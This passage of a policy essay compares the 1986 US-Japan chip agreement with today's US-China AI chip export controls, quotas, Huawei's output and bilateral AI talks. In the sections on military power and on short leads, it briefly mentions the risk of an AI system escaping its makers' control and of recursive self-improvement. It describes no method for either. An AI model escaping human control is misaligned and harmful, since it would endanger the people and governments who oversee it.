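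The two sides soon differed over what they had agreed, much as Washington and Tokyo had in 1986. The White House wrote in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls. In May 2026 the April 2025 controls were still tightly restricting some exports, according to The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026). After a summit, the White House announced that China would deal with the shortages, but the Chinese commerce ministry's summary of the meeting didn't mention rare earths. Henry Sanderson of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told S&P Global (2026) that the wording suggested China would keep its licensing system. The suspended controls were due to return on 10 November 2026.

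Bresnick thinks the rare-earth controls frightened Washington into a "tech détente". In December 2025 the White House endorsed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip more advanced than any it had allowed there under the existing rules. Bresnick, who wants stricter controls, may overstate the role of fear, since Nvidia was also lobbying for the sales. Retaliation has not stopped Washington from adding controls. Days before Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen in November 2026, the Commerce Department barred Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in overseas data centres without a licence. Rhodium expects worry about retaliation to keep the United States from committing fully to either strict controls or open trade.

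The 1987 sanctions are the part of the precedent that this difference weakens most. The tariffs moved Japanese companies partly because Japan had no good way to retaliate. A similar penalty on China is unlikely to work with as little harm to the United States. But dependence also limited the United States in 1987, which is why it didn't put tariffs on Japanese chips. It faces the same limit today, and there are now more things it can't safely tax or lose.

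China also has more power over its companies than Japan did. MITI couldn't make chipmakers obey until American tariffs frightened them. Beijing has told data-centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers, and as of June 2026 it had not approved imports of the H200 even though Washington would allow them. Japan's government promised more than it could deliver, but we can infer little about China from that, because the bigger doubt there is whether the government would want to deliver. In both cases, though, brokers and smugglers have evaded controls, getting around MITI in the 1980s and bringing chips into China today.

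### AI has no unit to price or count

DRAMs were interchangeable, so officials could set a minimum price for them and count how many crossed a border. AI models have no standard unit to price or count, and the gap between two models depends on the test. CAISI ran the same tests on GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which received these scores out of 100.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
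| High-school competition mathematics | 97.8 | 95.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| Turning known software flaws into working attacks | 21.4 | 57.2 |

The two models look equal on the first two tests because both answer nearly every question correctly. On the other two, the American model scores about two to three times as high. The summary figures in the press hide this difference. Stanford put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October.

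Measuring the gap in time is easier to understand, but the gap grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, Raschka's method put it 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, though neither it nor the American model it had matched had changed. A government could therefore make the gap look large or small by choosing when to measure.

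The closest equivalent to a chip's price is what a lab charges for access to its model, and Moonshot charges much less for Kimi K3 than American labs do for their best models. American labs might call that dumping. But anyone can download the weights for free and run them on their own machines, so customs has no shipment to tax. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

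The price floors, the 20 percent target and the 1988 shortage have no direct equivalent for AI models. Japanese companies could hold back chips, but a lab can't take back model weights that thousands of people have copied. The disputes over measurement do carry over. Washington and Tokyo couldn't agree on the foreign share of Japan's chip market, even though they were counting physical goods. The chips that train AI models are still goods with prices, serial numbers and a limited supply, so the 1986 agreement's effects on the chip market are much more relevant to compute than to model capability.

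### Military power and loss of control

The 1986 agreement was mainly about sales. Security was a minor concern, and the United States did not expect Japan to use the chips against it.

Military use of AI is a central worry in the rivalry with China. Bresnick cites a Georgetown University study of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents, which include requests for drone swarms, systems that advise commanders and software to aim at satellites. The AI company DeepSeek appears repeatedly in the documents. *A Costly Illusion of Control* replies that the companies building China's best models are civilian, with little or no link to the military. Both can be true, because an army can use a civilian model once it is public. Bresnick concedes that many of the requests are small and that some uses, such as recognising objects in pictures, don't need advanced chips. The case for denying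 China compute is therefore stronger for large language models than for drones.

The 1986 agreement had a commercial purpose, so its net cost to the United States counts heavily against it. A control that kept a rival from gaining a military advantage could be worth a loss many times that size. But a security policy that enriched its target, as the 1986 agreement did, would be worse than a commercial policy that did the same.

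Some of today's aims have no counterpart in the 1980s. Anthropic and others fear that people could lose control of very capable AI systems, and they want limits on how fast labs develop them. In their view, as Rhodium summarises it, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too, and chip controls would make that possible. *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues instead that the controls have blocked any international system of AI safety, because such a system needs China. That claim is too strong, because the new chip rule did not prevent a modest agreement in November 2026. Within days of the rule, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US treasury secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

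In 1986 a contract won by Motorola was usually one lost by a Japanese firm, so a market-share target for one side could be met only at the other's expense. Neither the United States nor China gains if an AI system escapes its makers' control. An agreement limited to that danger would rest on a common interest that the 1986 agreement lacked, so Japan's reluctance to open its market is a poor guide to how China would respond to such an offer. The dispute over unclear wording is a better guide, because the vague clause on third-country markets led to sanctions even though Washington and Tokyo both wanted to avoid a trade war.

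### How much a short lead matters

Companies that fell behind in chips could recover. American companies did so by making other products, and Samsung started late but came to lead in DRAMs, because latecomers had another chance with each new generation.

Such comebacks may not be possible in AI if models speed up the development of their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Labs have done some of this for years, for example by having models write code. Rhodium says full self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, is not yet possible but may be near. It considers the main open question for American policy to be whether that step would give the front-runner a decisive lead or play out gradually.

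Suppose Chinese labs are three months behind, and AI tools triple the speed of American research while Chinese research stays at its present speed. Each quarter, American labs would make nine months' worth of progress at today's pace and Chinese labs would make three, so the gap would grow by six months' worth. If both sides sped up equally, Chinese labs would stay three months behind, but those three months would contain three times as much progress as they do now.

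Measurements don't yet show the gap widening. AISI found that the gap in hacking skills had narrowed since 2025. Followers also benefit from AI that helps with research, including models they can download. But a widening gap would first appear in the labs' newest models, which they keep to themselves. Compute could also widen the gap. Rhodium estimates that in 2027 the United States will have six or seven times as much compute as Chinese firms can access under a lenient policy, and twelve times as much under a strict one.

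If the fast version is right, Americans can no longer take comfort from their own recovery, and Samsung's patient catching up is no longer a useful example. The price floors become a more important warning, because they relied on cost figures that were two quarters old, about twice today's lag between the best open-weight model and the frontier. The deal of July 1986 came thirteen months after the SIA's petition. If negotiators took that long over AI, they would be writing rules for models that nobody at the frontier still used.

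### How Chinese writers read Japan's experience

Chinese commentators have been studying the 1980s since the trade war with the United States began in 2018, and many conclude that concessions don't work. *What can we learn from U.S.-Japan trade war of 1980s?* (2019), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, describes Japan making repeated concessions, including the 20 percent share for American chips, while Washington kept demanding more.

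CGTN wrongly dates the 100 percent tariffs to 1985, a year before the agreement, as if they had forced Japan to sign. Japan signed in 1986, and the tariffs followed in 1987. The correct order supports CGTN's lesson better. CGTN also leaves out the American complaint that dumping had continued in third countries.

*China Has to Learn From Past U.S. Trade War With Japan* (2018), an opinion article in Caixin Global, interprets the 1980s dispute as an attempt to hold back a rival's technology. It calls American and Chinese demands "fundamentally irreconcilable" and urges China to prepare for a long contest. In the South China Morning Post's *Lessons from an old trade war*, an unnamed adviser to the Chinese government said the Trump administration was using tactics similar to those of the 1980s. Members of Japan's ruling elite may have encouraged this view. According to a column in the same newspaper,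 they had privately warned the Chinese for years that China would be next.

Academic writers are more interested in why Japan declined. Feng Zhaokui, a Japan specialist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in *The lesson from Japan* (2023) that Washington cultivated rivals to Tokyo in Korea and Taiwan. American companies did help Samsung, but the US government put duties on Korean DRAMs in 1993, which counts against his claim. Feng advises China's chipmakers to work with the firms that build their equipment and to keep experienced teams together. He also wants China to keep its market open so that foreign companies have a reason to resist their own governments.

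A 2022 Peking University commentary in the financial newspaper 第一财经日报 gives most weight to American industrial policy. It argues that Sematech standardised chipmaking equipment, which let low-cost newcomers into the DRAM business and destroyed Japan's advantage. The commentary accepts the common view that the root of Japan's decline lay in its own companies, but says they struggled to recover because Sematech excluded them when it later admitted foreign members. American evidence on Sematech is less favourable. The commentary also describes the 20 percent share in the 1991 agreement as a floor, although the text explicitly says it was not.

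Other economists in China worried more about a currency deal like the one Japan accepted in 1985 than about chips. Guo's *China seeks to avoid fate of Japan in US trade war deal* reports that they met Japanese scholars in Beijing and asked how to avoid "lost decades" like Japan's.

Most of this comes from state media and universities, so it is better evidence of what Chinese readers are told than of how Chinese negotiators think. But China's behaviour is consistent with it. Bresnick writes that Beijing expects Washington to cut off chips at any moment and will go on building its own industry whether or not a pause is in force. If Chinese leaders do believe that Japan gained nothing from its concessions, they will put little trust in an American offer to relax controls in return for Chinese promises. Part of the reason is that the secret 1986 letter became grounds for tariffs within months.

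### Bargaining with allied suppliers

The closest match for the Japan of 1986 may be today's American allies. Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea make the machines, materials, memory and processors that AI needs. They rely on the United States for their security and sell a great deal to it, and Washington is again asking friendly governments to make private companies give up sales.

In 2019 the United States barred American firms from selling chips to Huawei, which then bought them from Taiwan and South Korea, much as American buyers had turned to South-East Asia for memory chips in 1986. Bown writes that Washington responded by threatening to cut off the American software and equipment that the Taiwanese and Korean chipmakers needed. The broader controls of October 2022 drew in Japan and the Netherlands "unwillingly", according to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, and both have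 continued to resist some of the details.

The allies have a lot to lose by complying. About 60 percent of South Korea's chip exports went to China in 2021, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The allies also have more to bargain with than Japan had in the 1980s. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Semiconductor chokepoints define U.S.-China rivalry* lists Taiwan's chip industry, Japanese cars and Korean shipbuilding among the strengths that stood out in negotiations over the 2025 American tariffs.

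The 1986 record on sanctions and evasion applies more directly to these allies than to China. It applies less well to their companies' motives, because Japanese firms profited from the restraint Washington asked for, while a Dutch or Korean supplier that stops selling to China loses the order. COCOM, the Cold War committee that restricted sales to communist countries, is a better precedent for those motives.

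Pressure on an ally can also use up goodwill. After the quarrel over the 20 percent target, a Japanese official said his country would never negotiate such an arrangement again. Just Security's *Trump's Chip Strategy Needs Recalibration* says that Washington's unilateral approach has frustrated its allies and left enforcement gaps that China can exploit, and it recommends treaty-level commitments. Zhao's *地缘技术视角下的美国对华芯片遏压* (2023) lists disagreements with allies and with American chip companies among the limits on Washington's "chip alliance". *U.S. Technology Competition with China and China's Countermeasures*, by two Chinese economists, advises Beijing to improve its relations with America's allies for that reason.

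## Chip export controls, sales quotas and the growth of Chinese suppliers

The 1986 price floors governed what Japanese companies charged Americans, whereas Washington's main tool against China limits what American companies may sell abroad. The United States is now in roughly the position Japan was in during the 1988 chip shortage. American firms are holding back AI chips, Chinese labs do not have enough of them, and Huawei may be taking customers from Nvidia as Korean firms took some from Japanese chipmakers.

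### The rules from 2022 to 2025

Before 2022, American officials generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in important technologies. When the first Trump administration restricted sales to Chinese chipmakers in 2018, it blocked only some of the newest chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration adopted a much broader aim. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States would "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips and certain other technologies.

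*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) describes how the US export controls worked. Washington set a fixed performance limit for chips sold to China and lowered it over time. It also restricted sales of the machines that make advanced chips, so that Chinese firms would struggle to produce substitutes. Phillips-Robins advised the US commerce secretary from 2023 to 2025, so this is partly an insider's account.

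Later rules closed gaps in the export controls. From November 2023, exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, tightened the rules on chips and chipmaking equipment again in December 2024. The United States now also bans sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. HBM is the stacked DRAM that AI processors need.

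In January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office, the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and a new control on the parameters of some closed models. After industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the framework, but it did not formally repeal it for another eighteen months. This left exporters unsure which older rules still applied, so the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the 2023 rule on Chinese-owned companies abroad was still in force.

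### Permission with a quota

In 2025 the Trump administration approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed more for running AI models than for training them. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, defended the decision by calling the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. In return Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales, according to The Monexus' *The Silicon Shield, Rehoused* (2026). When Donald Trump approved the more powerful H200 that December, he said the government would take 25 percent.

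The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, sets the formal terms for the H200. Officials previously presumed they would refuse a licence for such a chip, but they now decide case by case. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP), the bureau's measure of computing power, is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X also qualifies.

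The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or use up factory capacity that American customers need. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Sales of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. None of the listed conditions requires a payment to the government.

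Officials can check this quota more easily than the price floors of 1986, because counting shipments is simpler than estimating a company's costs. But the quota is generous. Phillips-Robins and Tan calculated that it could allow as many as 2 million H200s, and Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than that. The quota allows China one new H200 for every two that Americans buy, although Phillips-Robins and Tan estimated America's total stock of AI compute at nine to twelve times China's.

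They would prefer to limit sales so that the overall ratio stays around eight or nine to one, and to sell China only chips no better than those it can already make in volume. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, proposes stopping sales whenever the American lead falls below ten to one.

Either rule would need a reliable count of China's chips. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. Phillips-Robins and Tan point out that if officials updated the ratio once a year, one bad estimate would distort a year of sales. The price floors of 1986 were also based on old figures, but a wrong floor lasted only a quarter, while chips sold because of a bad estimate would keep working for years.

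### Beijing limits its own buyers

The quota has hardly mattered so far, because the Chinese government did not want its companies to fill it. In May 2026 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company had earned nothing from the H200 in China. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that in July Beijing told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might be below 200,000, less than half the number of more advanced chips that a single large data centre can use.

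Beijing held back because it worried that a flood of American processors would hurt China's own chip industry, and it called American chips a cybersecurity risk. It relented because Chinese labs were short of compute. Analysts told the journalist Coco Feng, in *Game-changer?* (2026), that the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency.

A week later, the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, a tenth of what the US government had cleared them to buy, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

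Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of the chips outside the mainland. But under the American rule, export licenses for Chinese-owned companies outside China would still normally be refused. Chinese regulators suggested Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border but counts as part of China under American export law, so it may be the only place that satisfies both governments.

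### Closing the rental route

The rule on renting American chips abroad took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it was bringing remote use into line with existing limits on shipments.

Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. About 570 chips at the January rule's performance ceiling would reach that threshold. Data centres that work together as one system count as one data centre. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), adds that data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

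The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. Officials think companies in these countries may pass the chips on to China. The rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made in foreign factories, and it repeals most of the 2025 framework.

Enforcement became stricter at the same time. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, on the Entity List, along with six other companies in South-East Asia. American firms need a licence to sell to companies on the list. Nvidia's board set up a permanent committee on national security and export controls, and the company's compliance staff now report to it. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*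 (Tao and Chi, 2026) cites a Beijing analyst who said this might lead Nvidia to restrict itself more than the law requires.

### What each tool does to rival suppliers

The price floors, the export bans and the H200 quota all restrict trade in chips, but the money ends up in different places.

| Tool | What happens to the sale | Who gets the money | What rival chipmakers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price floors and output cuts, 1986–91 | Japanese firms still sell, in smaller numbers and at higher prices | Mostly Japanese firms | Korean firms sell at the same high prices |
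| Ban on exports of AI chips | The American firm loses the sale | Chinese chipmakers, if they can supply a substitute | Chinese firms have the home market to themselves |
| Quota with a revenue share | The American firm sells up to a limit | The American firm and the US government | Chinese firms face some competition |

The 1986 agreement enriched the companies it restrained, but an export ban does not. Nvidia earns nothing from a chip it may not sell, and China's labs, the target of the ban, have to pay more or do without. The ban benefits companies such as Huawei, whose customers can't buy anything better. Each chip Huawei sells also gives it more experience and money for the next one, as protection has often done for new industries.

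The H200 quota is closer to the managed trade of the 1980s because officials, not buyers and sellers, decide how many chips may cross the border. But Japan's government pressed companies to buy American chips, while China's government presses them not to. Washington could hold Japan to a 20 percent figure, but it can't make buyers in China use their full quota.

The revenue share works like an export tax. If Nvidia charges $20,000 for a chip and wants to keep that amount after paying a 15 percent share, it has to raise the price to about $23,500. That would make Huawei's chips relatively cheaper, but Nvidia earns less if it leaves the price alone. Either way the government collects some of the money, as it would have from dumping duties in 1986. The share also gives Washington a small financial interest in approving more sales, which is awkward for a security policy.

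### Nvidia's lost market

*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the shares for the first half of 2026, using figures from the market researcher IDC. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI processors to China in those six months, down 44 percent from about 1.2 million a year earlier, and hardly any of them can have been H200s.

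Some forecasters expect the shift to go much further, including one cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Nvidia alone still had a third of the market in mid-2026, so its share would have to fall very sharply for Chinese suppliers to reach 90%.

Nvidia's decline in China is the best evidence that the controls are building up a rival, but the controls are only part of the cause. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) also lists Beijing's promotion of local chips and its requirement that companies get approval to import Nvidia's. Beijing could have taken both measures to build its own chip industry even without American controls. The controls probably made Chinese companies more willing to comply, since they could not rely on a supplier that Washington can cut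 off at any time.

### How many chips Huawei can make, and how good they are

A bigger share of the Chinese market is worth less if that market is short of chips. Huawei designs its Ascend processors, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, makes them on a 7-nanometre process. Smaller numbers mean newer processes that fit more transistors into the same space, and Taiwan's TSMC is already moving most of its advanced production to 2 nanometres and below.

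According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), TSMC's capacity in processes more advanced than 7 nanometres is over eleven times Huawei's and SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres. Because China can't buy the newest tools, SMIC can't make chips below 7 nanometres without a large share being defective.

Rhodium estimates that China could make between 1.2 million and just over 6 million of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2027, depending on what share of them work and how much manufacturing capacity goes to phone chips instead. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025. But Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. At that ratio, even 6 million Ascends would provide only as much computing power as 0.75 million to 1.2 million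 of Nvidia's best chips.

Other estimates are lower still. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei's total computing power still falls relative to Nvidia's, from 5 percent to 4 and then 2, because Nvidia's output and quality are both rising faster. The Institute for Progress, whose figures Feith cites, expects Huawei to produce about 1 to 2 percent as much computing power as the United States in 2026. The Council and Feith both want strict controls, so they have reason to stress Huawei's weakness. Rhodium is more neutral and reaches a similar conclusion about the size of the gap.

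Huawei's chips also use about 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same amount of computing. This matters less in China, because Rhodium expects the country to have far more spare electricity for data centres in 2030 than the United States, but it seriously handicaps sales of Chinese chips in countries where power is scarce.

Chinese reports describe faster progress. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei will have its next processor, the Ascend 960DT, ready early in 2027, three quarters ahead of its original plan. Huawei also promises a new generation every year until 2029. These are plans, which are weaker evidence than shipments, and Huawei itself forecasts that its chips will improve more slowly than Nvidia's.

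### The memory bottleneck

China may find it harder to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which each processor needs, than to make the processors themselves. Chinese firms stockpiled foreign HBM before the ban. Rhodium expects that once these stocks run out, the supply of Chinese HBM will limit how many Ascend chips Huawei can finish, however many processors SMIC produces.

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main DRAM maker, planned to start mass production of HBM in 2026. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November. Huawei was selling processors with what it called its own HBM, but it had not said who made the memory.

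In ordinary DRAM, CXMT's rise looks much more like Korea's in 1988. Its share of world production capacity rose from 10 percent in 2024 to over 16 percent in 2026, but its products are two to three years behind the best. In September it announced mass production of its fifth generation of DRAM. The established makers have moved capacity to HBM, and the resulting shortage lets CXMT earn a great deal from chips it already knew how to make. It sold shares to the public in July and plans to spend heavily on new plants.

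Demand for AI caused the current shortage, not export controls. The controls have worked where they apply most directly, in HBM, and CXMT has grown fastest in the products where the world's leading chipmakers have left it room in the market.

Korean chipmakers could license foreign designs and buy the newest equipment, an advantage that CXMT lacks. Chinese firms have to catch up while governments try to keep the best tools from them.

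### What Chinese labs say about compute

Alibaba and Zhipu, now Z.ai, acknowledged early in 2026 that their models were behind American ones and partly blamed a lack of compute. On a call in May, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the largest American models had 800 billion active parameters, the part of a model in use at any moment. He said Chinese labs were stuck at tens of billions because they could not train anything bigger.

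Liang thinks the shortage also affects researchers. They learn less in a lab with too little compute to run many experiments, and the best ones leave for labs that have more. American AI firms spent about five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025.

These statements call for some caution, because a lab that blames its chips has an excuse for a weaker model and an argument for more import permits. But Liang was talking to investors, who would not have been pleased to hear about a shortage, and Beijing's decision to let in some H200s despite its own policy suggests that the shortage is real.

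It is harder to explain why Chinese models are only months behind with about a tenth of the compute. Ingenuity is part of the answer. Moonshot reported a model design change that made training about 25 percent more efficient for less than 2 percent more compute. Labs have also rented American chips abroad, used smuggled ones and trained on the outputs of American models. Nobody outside the labs knows how much each contributed. The November rule will provide some evidence, because it removes much of the rented compute without changing Chinese researchers' skill.

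### Have the controls speeded up self-sufficiency?

Critics of the controls can cite considerable evidence. *Innovation under Pressure*, in the journal American Affairs, finds that making chipmaking equipment at home has become Beijing's top industrial priority. In February 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was less worried than before about China's supply of advanced chips, according to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*.

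Since the middle of 2024, sales in China by the five leading foreign chip-equipment makers have fallen by about 3 percent a year, while sales by the five leading Chinese ones have grown by 36 percent a year. Foreign firms still have about three-quarters of the market. If both trends continued, Chinese toolmakers would overtake foreign ones in a little over three years. However, growth that fast seldom lasts once a firm is large, and the Chinese companies are weakest in lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

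The memory maker Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) is the best example for critics of the controls. After Washington put it on the Entity List in 2022, YMTC turned to Chinese suppliers, which reportedly now provide more than half of its tools. By early 2026 it had 13 percent of the world market for flash memory, the kind that stores data in phones. Rhodium notes that flash memory does not depend much on advanced lithography. Because AI processors do, YMTC's recovery is weak evidence of how soon SMIC could make a similar one.

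Defenders of the controls can accept all of this. One told The Cipher Brief that the controls "impose a large differential cost" on Chinese AI even with smuggling at its present level. The controls can speed up the growth of China's chip industry and still leave China short of compute for years, which defenders see as the purpose of the policy.

Rhodium's December 2026 scenarios allow a comparison of the two positions. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese firms could use. Under the lenient policy, Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud providers. Under the strict policy, Washington ends these rentals and H200 sales, and enforces its rules against smuggling.

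| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 17 times | 5 times |

If American policy has no effect on how fast Chinese production grows, the strict policy leaves a larger lead whether that growth is slow or fast. Huang argues that strict policy causes the fast growth. If he is entirely right, the choice is between a lenient policy with slow growth and a strict policy with fast growth. Both give a ratio of 5 in 2030, but the strict policy gives a much larger lead in 2027. On these numbers, the argument for selling depends on what happens after 2030, when China would have its own advanced chip industry under the strict policy but might still depend on American chips under the lenient one.

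Events in 2026 cast some doubt on whether selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American suppliers. Beijing kept promoting Chinese chips after Washington offered the H200. Three years of controls had given Beijing every reason to expect another ban, and a new offer could not remove that expectation. Huang may still be right that a steady supply from the start would have kept Chinese companies loyal to Nvidia.

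### The lesson of COCOM

From 1949 to 1994, the United States tried to hold back a rival's technology through COCOM, whose members included most of its NATO allies and, for most of that time, Japan. *Hard Then, Harder Now* compares that effort with today's controls on China.

Nobody knows how well COCOM worked. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran export controls at the US Defense Department, estimated that the controls had helped give the United States a lead of two to five years in electronics. Soon afterwards the CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. Philip Hanson, the historian of the subject, concluded only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint.

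The Soviet Union also had trouble using the technology it did get, which *Hard Then, Harder Now* considers perhaps the most important reason it fell behind. China's companies are much better at turning foreign technology into products, so the same controls should hold China back less. But Chinese chipmakers depend on foreign machines that only a handful of companies make and that need constant servicing. A smuggled lithography machine would be less useful to SMIC without the manufacturer's engineers than a smuggled computer was to a Soviet laboratory.

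Today's gap is close to Mountain's figure. Feith reports that Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which went on sale in 2026, is weaker than the H100 that Nvidia introduced in 2022. That puts Huawei at least four years behind, although, like the Soviet Union, it would have been behind even without controls.

COCOM's list of banned goods kept growing. Officials began with products such as computers and heavy trucks. After a 1976 report argued that manufacturing know-how mattered most, the Defense Department drew up a list of critical technologies in fifteen areas. Controls on China have spread in much the same way since Sullivan promised a "small yard" with a "high fence". They began with particular companies, then extended to chips, chipmaking tools, memory and the renting of computers in Malaysia. Each addition closed a real gap but also gave more companies in more countries a reason to resist.

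During the Cold War, the United States had trouble getting its allies to enforce export controls even when they agreed that the Soviet Union was a threat. In 1987, the year the United States imposed tariffs on Japanese electronics, American investigators found that Toshiba and a Norwegian firm, Kongsberg, had sold the Soviet Union milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers. Washington sometimes tried to impose its rules directly on allied companies, which caused crises with their governments. *Hard Then, Harder Now* predicts more trouble with allies over controls on China, because they feel less threatened by China than they did by the Soviet Union and sell far more to it.

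Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which supporters want to add to the annual defence bill. It would force the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing and supplying parts for controlled machines in Chinese chip plants. SMIC and CXMT depend heavily on those machines, which would gradually break down without servicing and parts. Rhodium thinks China could respond by restricting exports of tungsten, magnets or other materials that the toolmakers need.

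## What an AI agreement would have to monitor, and who could enforce it

Washington can withhold chips without Beijing's consent, but slowing AI development in both countries would take an agreement, and each government would need to be able to check whether the other was complying. So far the two have agreed to talk, to warn each other about accidents and to keep humans in control of weapons. They have published very little about how any of this would work.

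### What the two governments have agreed

| When and where | What they agreed on AI | What they put in writing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Lima | A human, not AI, should decide whether to use a nuclear weapon | A short, non-binding statement |
| May 2026, Beijing | To start official talks | No AI agreement |
| September 2026, Washington | A regular AI Dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents | One item in a list of eight |
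| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | American officials' accounts, and a general Chinese line on human control |

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached the Lima understanding at their last meeting before Biden left office. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a prize essay by the student Charlie Andrade, calls it a bigger step than the two countries had taken on any other common problem since about 2009, though this overlooks their joint climate pledges of 2014. Neither side can check that the other is keeping the promise without access to its nuclear command systems.

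Donald Trump and Xi Jinping signed nothing on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. They discussed shared safety standards but reached no agreement on them, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), and the US trade representative said chip controls never came up. They did agree to start AI talks between their governments, the first under Trump, according to *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

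The first exchange took place that September during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi visited Washington days later. The official text, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sets up a "communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with another exchange in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that both governments confirmed the channel.

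The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, another EconoTimes article reported that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

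The Shenzhen understanding is vaguer still. Bessent described it in three different ways to CNBC on 20 November, in remarks that AsiaOne reproduced. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that picks its own target in a small raid would break the first version but probably not the third.

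In Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the same meeting, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. The account doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

### Proposals to slow development

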